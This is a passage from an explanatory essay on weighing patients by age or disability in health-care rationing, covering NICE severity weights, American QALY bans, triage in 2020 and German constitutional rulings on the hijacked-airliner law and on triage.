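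The reply works only for people who live under the rule from the beginning. If a country adopted it tomorrow, today's 75-year-olds would get the low priority without ever having had the high one. Daniels recognized this problem and distinguished fairness between age groups from fairness between birth cohorts, which are groups of people born around the same time. He held that unequal treatment of age groups can be fair, but that each cohort should get a roughly similar return from the system over its lifetime. Brauer argues that the two problems are more closely connected than Daniels first thought. Medicine also changes too fast for the exchange to be exact. Someone who is 75 in 2026 was 30 in 1981, when many of today's treatments did not exist.

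Treating everyone alike over a lifetime is also not enough to make a rule fair. A rule that refused life-saving care to everybody during their fortieth year would do that, and no one would call it fair. The defender still needs Williams's or Daniels's argument to explain why old age is the right time to go without care.

Age may be a poor guide to how good a life someone has had. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, accepts for the sake of argument that fairness concerns whole lives, but denies that this justifies putting the old last. Some 70-year-olds have lived with poverty, racism or disability and have had worse lives than many people half their age. Davies, then 34, writes that if he died that day, his life would have been no worse overall than the lives of some people aged 70 or more. A hospital that always put him ahead of any 70-year-old could make lifetime inequality worse.

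How often that would happen depends on what one counts. A 70-year-old would have had fewer QALYs than a 34-year-old in perfect health only if the older person's health score had averaged less than 0.49 from birth, which must be rare. Davies's objection is stronger if the aim is to equalise welfare or opportunity, which vary more than QALYs and which no hospital can measure. It also counts more against a cut-off at 70 than against a preference for a 20-year-old over a 90-year-old.

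Davies makes an exception for children, because anyone who dies in childhood is among the worst off on any of these measures. He thinks there might be a case for moving children up the queue, though not for moving old people down it. The two policies differ in how they treat middle-aged patients. Priority for children would put a child before a 50-year-old and treat a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old alike, while low priority for old people would treat the child and the 50-year-old alike and put both before the 80-year-old.

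The lifetime reply rests on a real difference between age rules and racist ones, and a stable rule, introduced gradually, could give everyone a fair exchange. But it doesn't resolve Harris's complaint, because a 75-year-old who needs the treatment today is unlikely to be consoled by the priority they had at 30 and never used.

### What surveys find

Most people favour the younger patient when the ages are far apart, but fewer find the choice easy as the gap narrows. Davies reports a survey in which P. A. Lewis and M. Charny asked people which of two patients they would treat. Between patients aged 5 and 70, 94% chose the child, and 74% found the comparison easy. Between 35 and 60, 80% chose the younger patient, and 40% found it easy. Between 2 and 8, 54% gave no answer, and only 8% found it easy.

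Many other researchers have asked about pairs of ages that are far apart, such as 30 and 70 or 10 and 60. Davies points out that the answers can't show whether people want to favour the young, disfavour the old or both. To test support for a cut-off at 70, a researcher should ask about patients just under and just over that age. Paul Dolan and colleagues found in several studies that age clearly mattered to people, but that they disagreed about when it should matter, except in choices between children and adults.

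According to *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives*, people's choices in hypothetical cases fit the fair innings principle best. Proportional shortfall, which gives priority to those who lose the largest share of their remaining health, came second, and severity of illness came third.

Discussion can move people both toward and away from using age in coverage decisions. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* compares participants' opinions before and after they deliberated about what public insurance should cover. Beforehand, three participants said that using age was discriminatory or breached equality. Afterwards, four thought that personal characteristics should play no part in the decision, and one of the four also objected to cost-per-QALY methods for this reason. Others had come to support using age on the grounds that treating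 old people tends to cost more and achieve less. The numbers are tiny, but they give some reason for caution about treating quick survey answers as settled views.

### Britain's "wider societal benefit"

Britain came close to weighing patients by their contribution to the economy. In July 2013 the Department of Health asked NICE to take account of "wider societal benefits" when judging new drugs. PharmaTimes' *NICE rejects “wider societal benefit” test for new drugs* (2014) describes the department's method, which put a money value on the difference between what patients produce and what they consume.

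Suppose a 40-year-old produces £10,000 a year more than she consumes, and a retired man of 80 consumes £10,000 more than he produces. A drug that gives each of them another year adds £10,000 to the total for her and subtracts £10,000 for him. The drug therefore scores worse on this measure the better it works for retired people. The reasoning resembles Murray's, but his curve gave a year at 80 a low weight, while this calculation could give it a negative one.

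In January 2014, NICE responded to a Telegraph article by stating that it would be wrong "morally and legally" to consider an older patient of less value to society. Later that month, its staff told the board that people are on average most productive when young or middle-aged, even when unpaid work such as caring is included, and that the department's method did not fit NICE's appraisals.

In the House of Commons Health Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), NICE's chair, David Haslam, told MPs that a measure based on production risked discriminating by sex as well as by age, because women still earned less than men on average.

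NICE proposed a substitute, "wider societal impact", which ignored wages and counted the QALYs that patients lose to their disease. The MP Valerie Vaz pointed out that this still took age into account. NICE's chief executive, Andrew Dillon, replied that a treatment can give a 20-year-old decades in which to contribute to society, while someone of 70 or 80 has less time left. He conceded that once you measure such things, your judgment is "almost certainly influenced by age". His safeguard was to tell the committees that appraise drugs not to let this factor alone decide a case. Haslam also defended the committees' discretion, saying that if the job were only sums, "you could replace NICE with a computer".

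Discretion of this kind can protect older patients, but it can also leave part of the rule that decides a case unwritten. If a committee quietly offsets a written weight it finds unfair, outsiders can read the weight but not the correction.

The substitute failed for a different reason, which was that respondents to the consultation disagreed about it. The consultation drew more than 900 comments from 121 organisations and individuals. About a third of the organisations were drug companies or others in the industry, and another third were patient groups. In September 2014 NICE announced that its board had found no agreement among the respondents and would do more work before changing its methods.

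### Severity weights and age

At the time, NICE already gave extra weight to one group of patients. Since 2009 it had accepted a higher price for drugs that extended the lives of people who normally had less than two years to live. In 2022 it replaced that rule with the severity weights of 1.2 and 1.7 applied to Helen's QALYs earlier; less severe conditions keep a weight of 1. *NICE's severity modifier*, from the health economics research group OHE, notes that British surveys had typically found no public support for giving extra weight to end-of-life treatments.

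NICE measures severity by the future health that patients lose under the standard care they would otherwise get. In *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals*, Wailoo (2024) describes the two measures involved, both of which use discounted QALYs:

- Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs the disease takes away.
- Proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of the QALYs the patients would otherwise have had left.

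Under its 2022 cut-offs, NICE gives a disease a weight of 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of the QALYs they would otherwise have had left, and 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight.

One hypothetical disease strikes at 30 and another at 75. Without the disease, the younger patients would have 50 years left at an average health score of 0.9, and the older patients would have 12 years at 0.75. At NICE's usual discount rate of 3.5%, that is 21.1 QALYs for each younger patient and 7.2 for each older one.

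| Share of remaining QALYs lost | Disease at 30 | Disease at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.7 lost, weight 1.2 | 4.3 lost, weight 1 |
| 90% | 19.0 lost, weight 1.7 | 6.5 lost, weight 1.2 |
| 96% | 20.3 lost, weight 1.7 | 7.0 lost, weight 1.7 |

The rule doesn't use age, yet it gives the younger group a higher weight than the older group in two of the three rows. People with 7.2 QALYs left can't lose 12, so the older group can qualify for extra weight only through the proportional measure. They do qualify that way when a disease is about to kill them, as in the last row.

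The difference can decide whether the health service pays for a drug. NICE's usual upper limit is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. Suppose each disease takes away 90% of its patients' remaining health, and a new drug for each costs £50,000 per QALY. Dividing that cost by the weights gives about £29,400 for the disease that strikes at 30, which is within the range, and about £41,700 for the one that strikes at 75, which is above it.

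*Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion* concludes that any test of severity based on lost QALYs must give older patients somewhat lower priority, as long as lifespans have a limit. It reports similar worries in Norway and Sweden. Whether this counts as ageism depends on whether Williams or Harris is right. A supporter of fair innings would see the first two rows as roughly right but might object to the third, where people who have had 75 years get the full 1.7.

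Some patients lose out under any such weight, and nobody in the appraisal represents them. Dillon told MPs in 2014 that the health service gave up about one QALY elsewhere for every £20,000 it spent on something new. At that rate, a drug costing £50,000 per QALY takes two and a half QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. NICE multiplies the gain by 1.7 but doesn't weight the loss, although some of those other patients may be severely ill too.

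### What British law allows

The Equality Act 2010 protects people from age discrimination. *Age-related references in national public health, technology appraisal and clinical guidelines* dates the ban on age discrimination in health services to October 2012 and notes that the Act allows exceptions with "objective justification". According to *Quality of life in elderly ICU survivors before the COVID-19 pandemic*, the test is whether using age is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

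Age therefore has weaker protection than race or sex, because the Act offers no such general defence to a service that openly treats people worse for being black or female. The same test applies to a rule that doesn't mention age but puts one age group at a particular disadvantage. The Act's protection against age discrimination in services starts at 18, so a hospital that put adults before children would not breach this part of it.

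An explicit age weight could be lawful in Britain if the health service named its aim and showed that the weight was a proportionate way to pursue it. Murray's curve would probably be hard to justify, because a hospital can ask whether a patient has dependants. The severity weights look easier to defend, because they are based on loss of health and give older patients a second way to qualify.

In April 2026, NICE's cost-effectiveness range rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, from between £20,000 and £30,000 (NICE, 2026). The government chose the figures and proposed regulations to give the health secretary power to direct NICE on them. The increase applies to patients of every age, but it widens the gap in pounds between the ceilings with and without a weight. *NICE’s new methods* put the old ceilings at £36,000 for a weight of 1.2 and £51,000 for 1.7, against £30,000 without a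 weight. The same weights now give £42,000 and £59,500, against £35,000.

In May 2025 NICE also commissioned a public dialogue on whether and how severity should count. The dialogue's recommendations include basing future decisions about the severity weights on public values rather than on the priorities of groups with a financial interest in them.

A more technical change could matter as much to older and younger patients. NICE planned to adopt a new set of health scores for calculating QALYs and to check how it would affect the number of drugs that qualify for a severity weight. Suppose patients with a disease lose 12.2 QALYs under the old scores and 11.8 under the new ones, and less than 85% of their remaining health under both. The disease's severity weight would fall from 1.2 to 1, even though no one had decided that those patients mattered less.

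## American bans on weighing patients by disability or age

NICE compares drugs by their cost per QALY and publishes its price limits. Congress has forbidden Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, to do the same. The main objection is that a year added to a disabled person's life counts for less than a year added to the life of someone in full health, for example 0.6 of a QALY instead of 1. Federal officials first called this kind of reasoning discrimination in 1992, when they rejected a plan from Oregon.

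### Oregon's list

Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the insurance programme for the poor that states run with federal money, to everyone below the poverty line. It planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked about 700 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature would fund the list from the top until the money ran out. The commission relied partly on a telephone survey that asked residents how bad it would be to live with various symptoms and limitations. It then adjusted the order by hand to reflect community values, including "quality of life" and "ability to function".

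The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to approve the plan, and in August 1992 it refused. HHS (1992) found considerable evidence that the ranking was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's. It held that this premise was inconsistent with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

HHS objected most to the survey. Researchers had found that people without a disability rate life with that disability lower than people who have it do, and Oregon's commission had reported the same gap among its own respondents. The state's lawyers answered that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking, but HHS pointed to Oregon's own statistics. Replacing every survey value with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, more than 50 services at least 50 places, and one service 161 places.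 A move of that size could change whether the state funded a treatment.

The department also objected to individual entries. Oregon ranked liver transplants for most kinds of cirrhosis at line 366, where Medicaid would pay for them, and transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis at line 690, where it would not. HHS saw no medical evidence that the operation worked for one group and failed for the other, so the state seemed to be excluding people because of their alcoholism. HHS suggested that Oregon copy Medicare, which paid for these transplants if patients had enough social support during rehabilitation.

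None of this ruled out rationing. HHS told Oregon that it could consider the cost of procedures and any factor that neither took disability into account nor had a particular effect of excluding disabled people. HHS cited *Alexander v. Choate* (1985) as an example of a lawful limit. In that case, the Supreme Court let a state cut its hospital coverage from 20 days a year to 14.

The case against the survey was strong because Oregon's own data supported it. The objection to "ability to function" is harder to accept. HHS argued that valuing restored health and independence ranks people without disabilities above people with them. But patients have hip replacements and cataract operations mainly to regain function, and many of these patients are disabled. A ranking that ignored function would push those treatments down the list.

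Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, defended the refusal in a letter to the *New York Times*. He wrote that approval would have led to a lawsuit and kept Oregon from carrying out the plan for years. The next administration approved a revised version in March 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*, the state covered the first 568 lines of its treatment list and left out the 120 below them, which let it add 120,000 people to the 240,000 who already qualified. Both those who lost a treatment and those who gained insurance were mostly poor, and some in each group were disabled.

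Oregon later used QALYs despite the refusal. In its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022), the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, complained that the state was still using them and that federal officials did not check state plans for them. In 2024, Oregon's legislature considered a bill to remove them from the state's Prioritized List. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, thanked a House committee for backing the bill and attached the 1992 papers, including Sullivan's letter.

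### Section 1182

Section 1182 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars a research institute created by the act from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual’s disability", to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars the health secretary from using such a threshold or measure to decide what Medicare covers, what it pays or how its incentive programmes work. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC, 2023), which campaigns against QALYs, stresses that the ban covers similar measures, because a ban on QALYs alone would be easy to avoid by renaming the formula.

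The ban doesn't mention Medicaid or private insurers, and it concerns thresholds, so a researcher may still calculate QALYs. HHS itself publishes a dollar value per QALY in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), alongside its VSL of $14.1 million. HHS can therefore use QALYs to assess whether a food-safety rule is worth its cost, but not to set a limit on what Medicare pays for a drug.

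### Ten more years

Suppose a treatment gives two patients ten extra years each. One is in full health, with a score of 1, and gains 10 QALYs. The other has a lasting disability, with a score of 0.6, and gains 6. If the treatment costs $800,000 per patient, that is $80,000 per QALY for the first and about $133,000 for the second. An insurer with a limit of $100,000 per QALY would pay only for the first.

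In practice, analysts rarely compare two individuals like this. They average over everyone who would take a drug, so they use the same cost per QALY for a common heart medicine whether or not a patient is disabled. The discount falls mainly on drugs that extend life for people with a disabling disease, such as cystic fibrosis or muscular dystrophy. John Harris, who also opposed the use of age, called this double jeopardy because people who already have the misfortune of a disability get a lower claim to life-saving treatment as a result.

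In 1995 Peter Singer and three colleagues answered that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the QALY rule, because they would want the extra years to go where they would be best. This argument depends on accurate scores, and Oregon's survey had shown why the scores might be wrong. It is also less persuasive to someone who already has the disability, as the earlier discussion of Taurek suggested.

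One remedy is to take the scores from people who live with the condition. If they rate life with it at 0.85 instead of 0.6, ten extra years count as 8.5 QALYs, much closer to the 10 for someone in full health. But the value of a cure that improves ten years the patient would have lived anyway falls from 4 QALYs to 1.5, so the insurer has less reason to pay for it. The higher score therefore helps disabled people who want longer lives at the expense of those who want a better treatment for the condition.

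The equal-value life-year instead gives the same value to every year that a treatment *adds*, whatever the patient's health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American body that assesses drug prices, publishes this measure alongside the QALY. ICER scores each added year at roughly the average for the general population, but the table uses 1 to keep the sums simple. The last column shows a simplified version of another proposal, which counts added years in full and then adds any improvement in health.

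| Effect of the treatment | QALYs | Equal-value life-years | Years plus health gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years at 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten extra years at 0.6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten extra years, with a condition scored at 0.6 cured throughout | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| No extra years, but ten existing years rise from 0.6 to 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second and third rows show the problem with the equal-value measure. One drug keeps patients alive with the condition, and the other also cures it. Patients would prefer the cure, but both drugs score 10 because the measure counts the extra years in full whether or not patients still have the condition. A company that found the better drug could not use this measure to justify a higher price.

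The measure in the last column gives credit for the cure but has another odd result. If two patients who would otherwise die each get ten years in full health, it counts 14 for the one who used to be disabled and 10 for the other. Someone could defend the difference by arguing that the first patient gained more, but it is still a weight between lives, this time in the disabled patient's favour.

The National Council on Disability has described six alternatives, including the equal-value life-year and Health Years in Total, the source of the idea in the last column. Some modify the QALY and others avoid it. PIPC's *Understanding Alternative Methods and Metrics for Value Assessment* describes flaws in every approach and says that "No patient is average, and no measure of value should assume so." That is a fair warning about individual patients, but an insurer still has to set one rule for a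 drug across millions of members, including disabled people who depend on the same budget. Health economists argue that without a common measure, the money tends to go to whichever treatment has the best-known brand or the loudest supporters.

The equal-value measure directly addresses the discrimination complaint when a treatment only extends life. When a treatment mainly improves quality of life, the QALY seems better because it gives people in the worst health the most to gain. An insurer can look at both numbers, as ICER does, but must still choose between them when a drug both extends and improves life.

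### Ventilators in 2020

These disputes were about prices and coverage. In the spring of 2020, American hospitals expected to run out of ventilators, and states turned to their existing plans for deciding who would get one among patients who would all die without it.

Some plans excluded people by diagnosis. Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disability, advanced dementia or severe brain injury as possible poor candidates for a ventilator. Tennessee's excluded some people with advanced neuromuscular disease, including those with spinal muscular atrophy who needed help with daily activities. Pennsylvania's gave lower priority to patients with certain disabling conditions. Disability groups complained to the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the branch of HHS that enforces these laws. On 28 March OCR warned hospitals not to deny care because of stereotypes, assessments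 of quality of life or judgments of a person's worth based on disability or age.

The states changed their plans over the following months. Alabama withdrew the 2010 document in April and agreed not to single out particular disabilities or use blanket age cut-offs. Pennsylvania removed its automatic penalties that month and told hospitals to assess each patient on objective medical evidence. Tennessee in June and Utah in August dropped their categorical exclusions and told hospitals to judge patients by their chance of surviving in the short term rather than by long-term life expectancy. Both also barred hospitals from taking a ventilator that a patient had brought with them and giving it to someone else.

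Of the changes to the Tennessee and Utah plans, the one on life expectancy matters most for weights between lives. Suppose two patients each have a 70% chance of leaving hospital alive, and one would then live for five years and the other for 40. A rule that counts life-years strongly favors the second patient. The revised plans rank the two equally because they use short-term survival instead, as Germany's 2022 triage law also did.

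Not every lawyer thought disability law required this. Govind Persad argued in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* (2020) that hospitals relying on medical evidence instead of stereotypes may consider both a patient's chance of survival and life expectancy afterwards, even when this disadvantages people with some disabilities. OCR reached its results by agreement with the states, so no court had to decide between the two views.

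Even a rule limited to short-term survival can disadvantage disabled patients if it predicts survival poorly. Most plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. A higher total means a lower chance of survival. SOFA scores the brain using the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves on request.

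A fully alert woman with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak gets the full 4 for her eyes and 6 for movement, but only 1 of 5 for speech. Her total of 11 adds two SOFA points, as if illness had damaged her brain. Many plans grouped SOFA totals into bands, so two points could put her behind a patient who was just as likely to live. Someone on long-term dialysis can likewise get the maximum kidney score even though their condition has been stable for years.

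Tennessee and Utah told hospitals to adjust the score when a long-standing disability distorts it. Doctors then have to notice the distortion during an emergency and decide how many points to remove. The National Health Council, an association of patient organisations, raised the same two scales with OCR in its comment on the later federal rule.

An accurate score also leaves some disabled people worse off, because a patient with severe lung disease may really have a 40% chance of survival where others have 70%. In terms of the basic formula, OCR forbade giving disabled people lower weights and, in these plans, using life-years as the unit, but it did not object to hospitals using the probability of survival.

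### The Age Discrimination Act of 1975

Federal law on age is more permissive. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 protects people of all ages in every programme that receives federal money, but it has large exceptions. A programme may take age into account when this is reasonable and necessary to its normal operation or to a statutory objective. It may also use reasonable factors other than age, even if they affect one age group more. The act doesn't apply where another law sets benefits or eligibility by age, as Medicare law does.

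HHS's regulations turn the exception for normal operation into a test with four conditions:

- The programme uses age as a stand-in for some other characteristic.
- The programme needs to measure that characteristic.
- Age is a reasonable approximation of it.
- Measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

A cut-off that denied ventilators to everyone over 75 because older patients often die would probably fail the last condition, since doctors can examine each patient's lungs, heart and kidneys. A survival model that uses age along with those measurements is more likely to meet it, because nobody can observe a patient's chance of survival directly, and age may improve the estimate even after the model accounts for everything else.

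A fair innings rule would struggle with this test for another reason. Its supporters think age matters in itself, so they don't use it to predict anything. A hospital could argue that age stands in for "life already enjoyed", but it would have to show that its normal operation depends on measuring that.

The exception for reasonable factors other than age is harder to apply to life-years. A hospital that ranks patients by the years they have left could say it uses prognosis, not age. But for most patients, remaining years depend so heavily on age that ranking by age would give nearly the same order. Britain's proportionality test leaves a similar opening. The American test is more detailed about when age may serve as a proxy, and less detailed about which aims can justify using age for its own sake.

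### The 2024 rules

In spring 2024 HHS issued two sets of regulations that apply much more broadly than section 1182. One implements Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bars disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The other implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which also covers race, national origin, sex and age.

*Value assessment methods* (2024), section 84.57 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars recipients of HHS money from denying people a service, or making it harder for them to get, by using a measure that gives extra years of life less value because of a disability. The ban applies to state Medicaid programmes, hospitals and many insurers. It also covers tools they use through a contract or licence, so a state could not avoid it by buying a QALY report from somebody else.

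In the ten-year example, an insurer that refuses the disabled patient's treatment because it yields 6 QALYs instead of 10 has discounted life extension, so the rule applies. The rule doesn't apply if the insurer uses the same scores to value a drug that relieves pain without lengthening life. Douglas (2024) explains the rule in *Antidiscrimination Protections for People with Disabilities*, written for the National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, and argues that QALYs rest on subjective and discriminatory assumptions about quality of life.

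Advocates disagreed more about the wording than the aim. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) welcomed a rule that covered any measure, because a ban on QALYs by name would still allow similar methods. PIPC preferred the language of section 1182, which isn't limited to life extension. Limiting the rule to life extension seems useful to me, because otherwise a regulator might have to reject every measure that scores good health higher than poor health, and then no insurer could show that a treatment for a disability was worth paying for.

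The other rule, 45 CFR 92.210, concerns "patient care decision support tools". *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, from the law and consulting firm Manatt, lists HHS's examples, which range from flowcharts and equations to algorithms and software in medical devices. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* reports that the tools may be used for risk prediction, diagnosis, prognosis or treatment planning. The definition covers a ventilator score on paper as well as a neural network.

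Under this rule, hospitals and insurers must not discriminate through such tools. Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. HHS did not ban age or disability as inputs, and a good survival model may need both.

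Both provisions were still in force in late 2026, although courts and the government had removed other parts of the same regulations. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the gender-identity provisions of the Section 1557 rule. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the affected sections, which do not include 92.210. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for age and disability.

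On 23 September 2026 a court in Texas removed the Section 504 rule's requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting that suits their needs, at the joint request of the Justice Department and the states that had sued. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the main provisions the court removed, and section 84.57, the ban on discounting life extension, isn't among them. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026) confirms that the agreement left the rest of the rule in place. On 30 October HHS narrowed the definition of disability to exclude gender dysphoria that does not result from a physical impairment, which the disability rights group DREDF (2026) condemned. The new definition doesn't change the ban, but it may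 reduce the number of people who can rely on it.

### The bills to ban QALYs

Some members of Congress want a wider ban in statute, which is harder to repeal than a regulation. In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 for H.R. 485, which would have extended the ban on QALYs and similar measures to other federal health programmes. The Senate did not pass it. Democrats who opposed the bill said that "similar measures" was too vague and that the bill took money from a public health fund.

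Representative Kat Cammack introduced a successor, H.R. 3864, in June 2025. According to congress.wiki, it would stop Medicare, Medicaid, the children's insurance programme and federal employees' health plans from using QALYs and similar scores to decide what to cover, how much to pay or how to reward health plans. States could not avoid the ban through a waiver like the one Oregon sought. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

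Drug companies, as well as patient groups, have an interest in such a law, because they can charge more if insurers have no agreed limit on prices. That doesn't make the discrimination complaint wrong, but a ban that left insurers without any measure of value would cost patients money as well as protect them. The equal-value life-year might remain a legal alternative, depending on how broadly officials read "similar".

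### What counts as similar when a machine learns the score

Suppose a hospital group trains a model on its past records to rank patients for intensive care beds. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and nobody writes a weight for disability into it. Whether the score is "similar" to a QALY depends first on what the engineers trained the model to predict.

A model trained to predict QALYs gained is an easy case because it estimates the banned quantity, and a disabled patient's extra years count for less however complicated the calculation is. A harder case is a model that predicts which stroke patients will walk without help after six months. It has no explicit term for the value of life, but a woman who used a wheelchair before her stroke would score close to zero even if she would recover fully by her own standards. HHS objected to Oregon's "ability to function" criterion for much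 the same reason. Section 84.57 should apply if the hospital used the score to decide whom to keep alive, but if it used the score only to assign walking therapy, the prediction would be relevant and probably lawful.

Even a model that predicts survival and counts every survivor equally can carry forward unequal weights from doctors' past decisions. If doctors used to withdraw treatment earlier from people with Down's syndrome, more of those patients died, and the model learns to assign people with Down's syndrome a lower probability of survival. Its predictions may match the hospital's records closely and still underestimate how many would live with full treatment.

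An auditor could look for a discount by comparing patients with the same real chance of survival. Suppose disabled and non-disabled patients would each survive 70% of the time with full treatment, but the model gives the non-disabled patients 70 points and the disabled patients 55. If the hospital treats points as expected lives saved, it is counting each disabled patient as 55/70, or about 0.79, of a non-disabled patient. This implicit weight would be a fair basis for calling the score a similar measure. The 70% is hard to find, because the records show what happened under the treatment patients actually received.

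A lower average score for disabled patients would not by itself prove discrimination. Some conditions reduce the chance of survival, and in *Alexander v. Choate* the Supreme Court upheld the cut in hospital days even though disabled patients tended to need longer stays. The distinction between intended and unintended harm now matters more for race as well, because in July 2026 HHS removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin (LeadingAge, 2026). That change does not alter the disability or age rules, but there is rarely evidence that anyone intended the effects of a learned score.

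Section 1182 leaves another gap because it prohibits a *threshold*, and a hospital that ranks patients doesn't set one in advance. If the hospital has ten free beds, the tenth patient's score still becomes the cut-off, and the eleventh patient is refused just as they would be under a published limit. Section 84.57 handles this better because it applies to any tool a hospital uses to deny or limit a service.

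Deleting disability from the inputs might not remove the discount, because the model could still infer disability from prescriptions, past diagnoses or a record of home care. It would also let the hospital argue that its duties under 92.210 to identify the tool and reduce its risks did not apply, since no input would plainly measure disability. The general ban on discrimination would still cover the tool, but an auditor would need to know which patients were disabled to show a violation.

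## The German and European ban on weighing people by personal characteristics

American rules on disability and age come from statutes that protect particular groups in particular programmes, while German courts start from the first article of the constitution, the Basic Law, which makes human dignity inviolable. Most German legal scholars think this article forbids the state to trade innocent lives against each other. Part of this principle, a ban on weighing people by their personal characteristics, now applies to driverless cars throughout the European Union. A German law also applied the ban to hospital patients, but that law is void.

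### The hijacked airliner

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the defence minister to have the air force shoot down a plane if hijackers were about to use it to kill people on the ground. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged this power, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void.

The Federal Constitutional Court gave two reasons for voiding the provision, according to its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). First, the federal parliament had no power to pass it, because the constitution lets the armed forces help in disasters but not with military weapons. That was enough to void the provision, but the court also held that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board violates their right to life and their dignity.

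The dignity argument is that the state treats the passengers and crew of a hijacked plane as objects if it orders the plane shot down. They can't escape or influence what happens to them, so the state alone decides that they will die, and it uses their deaths to save others. This denies them the value that every human being has for their own sake. The state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may do so only by means that the constitution permits.

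The court considered several ways around this conclusion and rejected them all:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. The judges called this idea a fiction.
- Passengers do not become part of the weapon. To say so is to stop seeing them as people.
- Passengers do not owe their lives to the state in this situation, whatever they might owe if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself.
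- Passengers do not lose protection because they are about to die anyway. The constitution protects each life equally, "regardless of the duration of their physical existence".

The last point matters most for weights between lives. Suppose a plane carrying 100 innocent people is 20 minutes away from a stadium holding 50,000. The 100 have about 33 hours of life left in total, or roughly 0.004 life-years. A rule that counts life-years would give them almost no weight, but the court gave them the same protection as anyone else.

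The judges also doubted that anyone could know the passengers were doomed. Vereinigung Cockpit, the pilots' association, had told them that a fighter jet can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, so the hijackers' aims usually remain a guess until the end. The cabin crews' union added that the situation on board can change within seconds. A minister would therefore have to give the order on suspicion.

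This practical argument is easier to accept than the claim that the state uses the passengers' deaths as a means. A missile would stop an empty plane just as well, so the deaths save nobody and are a foreseen side effect. The court's conclusion can still hold, but it then depends heavily on a moral difference between killing people and failing to rescue them, which many philosophers dispute.

The court found that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because attackers can turn back at any moment and the state treats them as responsible persons when it holds them to the consequences of their actions. The court thus allowed the state to distinguish between people by their conduct.

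In terms of the basic formula, the court removed one action from the list of options before anyone could add up the harm. It did not set any weights, so the judgment does not mean that one death is as bad as 50,000. The state may still try to save as many people as possible when it can do so without killing anyone, which is why the judgment could not settle how hospitals should share out scarce beds.

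### Intensive care beds

When the pandemic began, Germany had no law on who should get an intensive care bed if there were too few, only recommendations from medical societies. Nine people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected, and the court agreed. *The legislator must take effective measures* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021) reports that the Basic Law forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and that the legislature breached it by doing nothing to prevent this in triage. The order itself (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021) let the legislature choose how to provide the protection, as long as it worked.

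Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the law applied when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage, and it contained four main rules:

- Doctors could choose between patients only by their current and short-term probability of survival.
- They could not consider disability, age or frailty.
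- They could not take a bed or ventilator from a patient who already had it in order to give it to someone else.
- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

Section 5c was stricter about age than Britain's proportionality test because it allowed no justification for using age. A German hospital could not have used fair innings even to break a tie between a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same chance of survival.

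The ban on reallocating beds could lead to more deaths. Suppose a patient on a ventilator has a 20% chance of surviving and a new arrival would have an 80% chance with it. If both had arrived together, the second would have received the ventilator under the law. Because the first patient is already using it, the second goes without. Over 100 such cases, about 60 more people die. The rule in effect gives extra weight to whoever came first. Its defenders can answer that ending someone's treatment to save another person is closer to shooting down the airliner than to choosing between two new arrivals.

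### The 2025 decision

Fourteen doctors, backed by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c. The Constitutional Court struck it down in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published that November. The official notice, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), states that the section is void because it is incompatible with Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects freedom of occupation.

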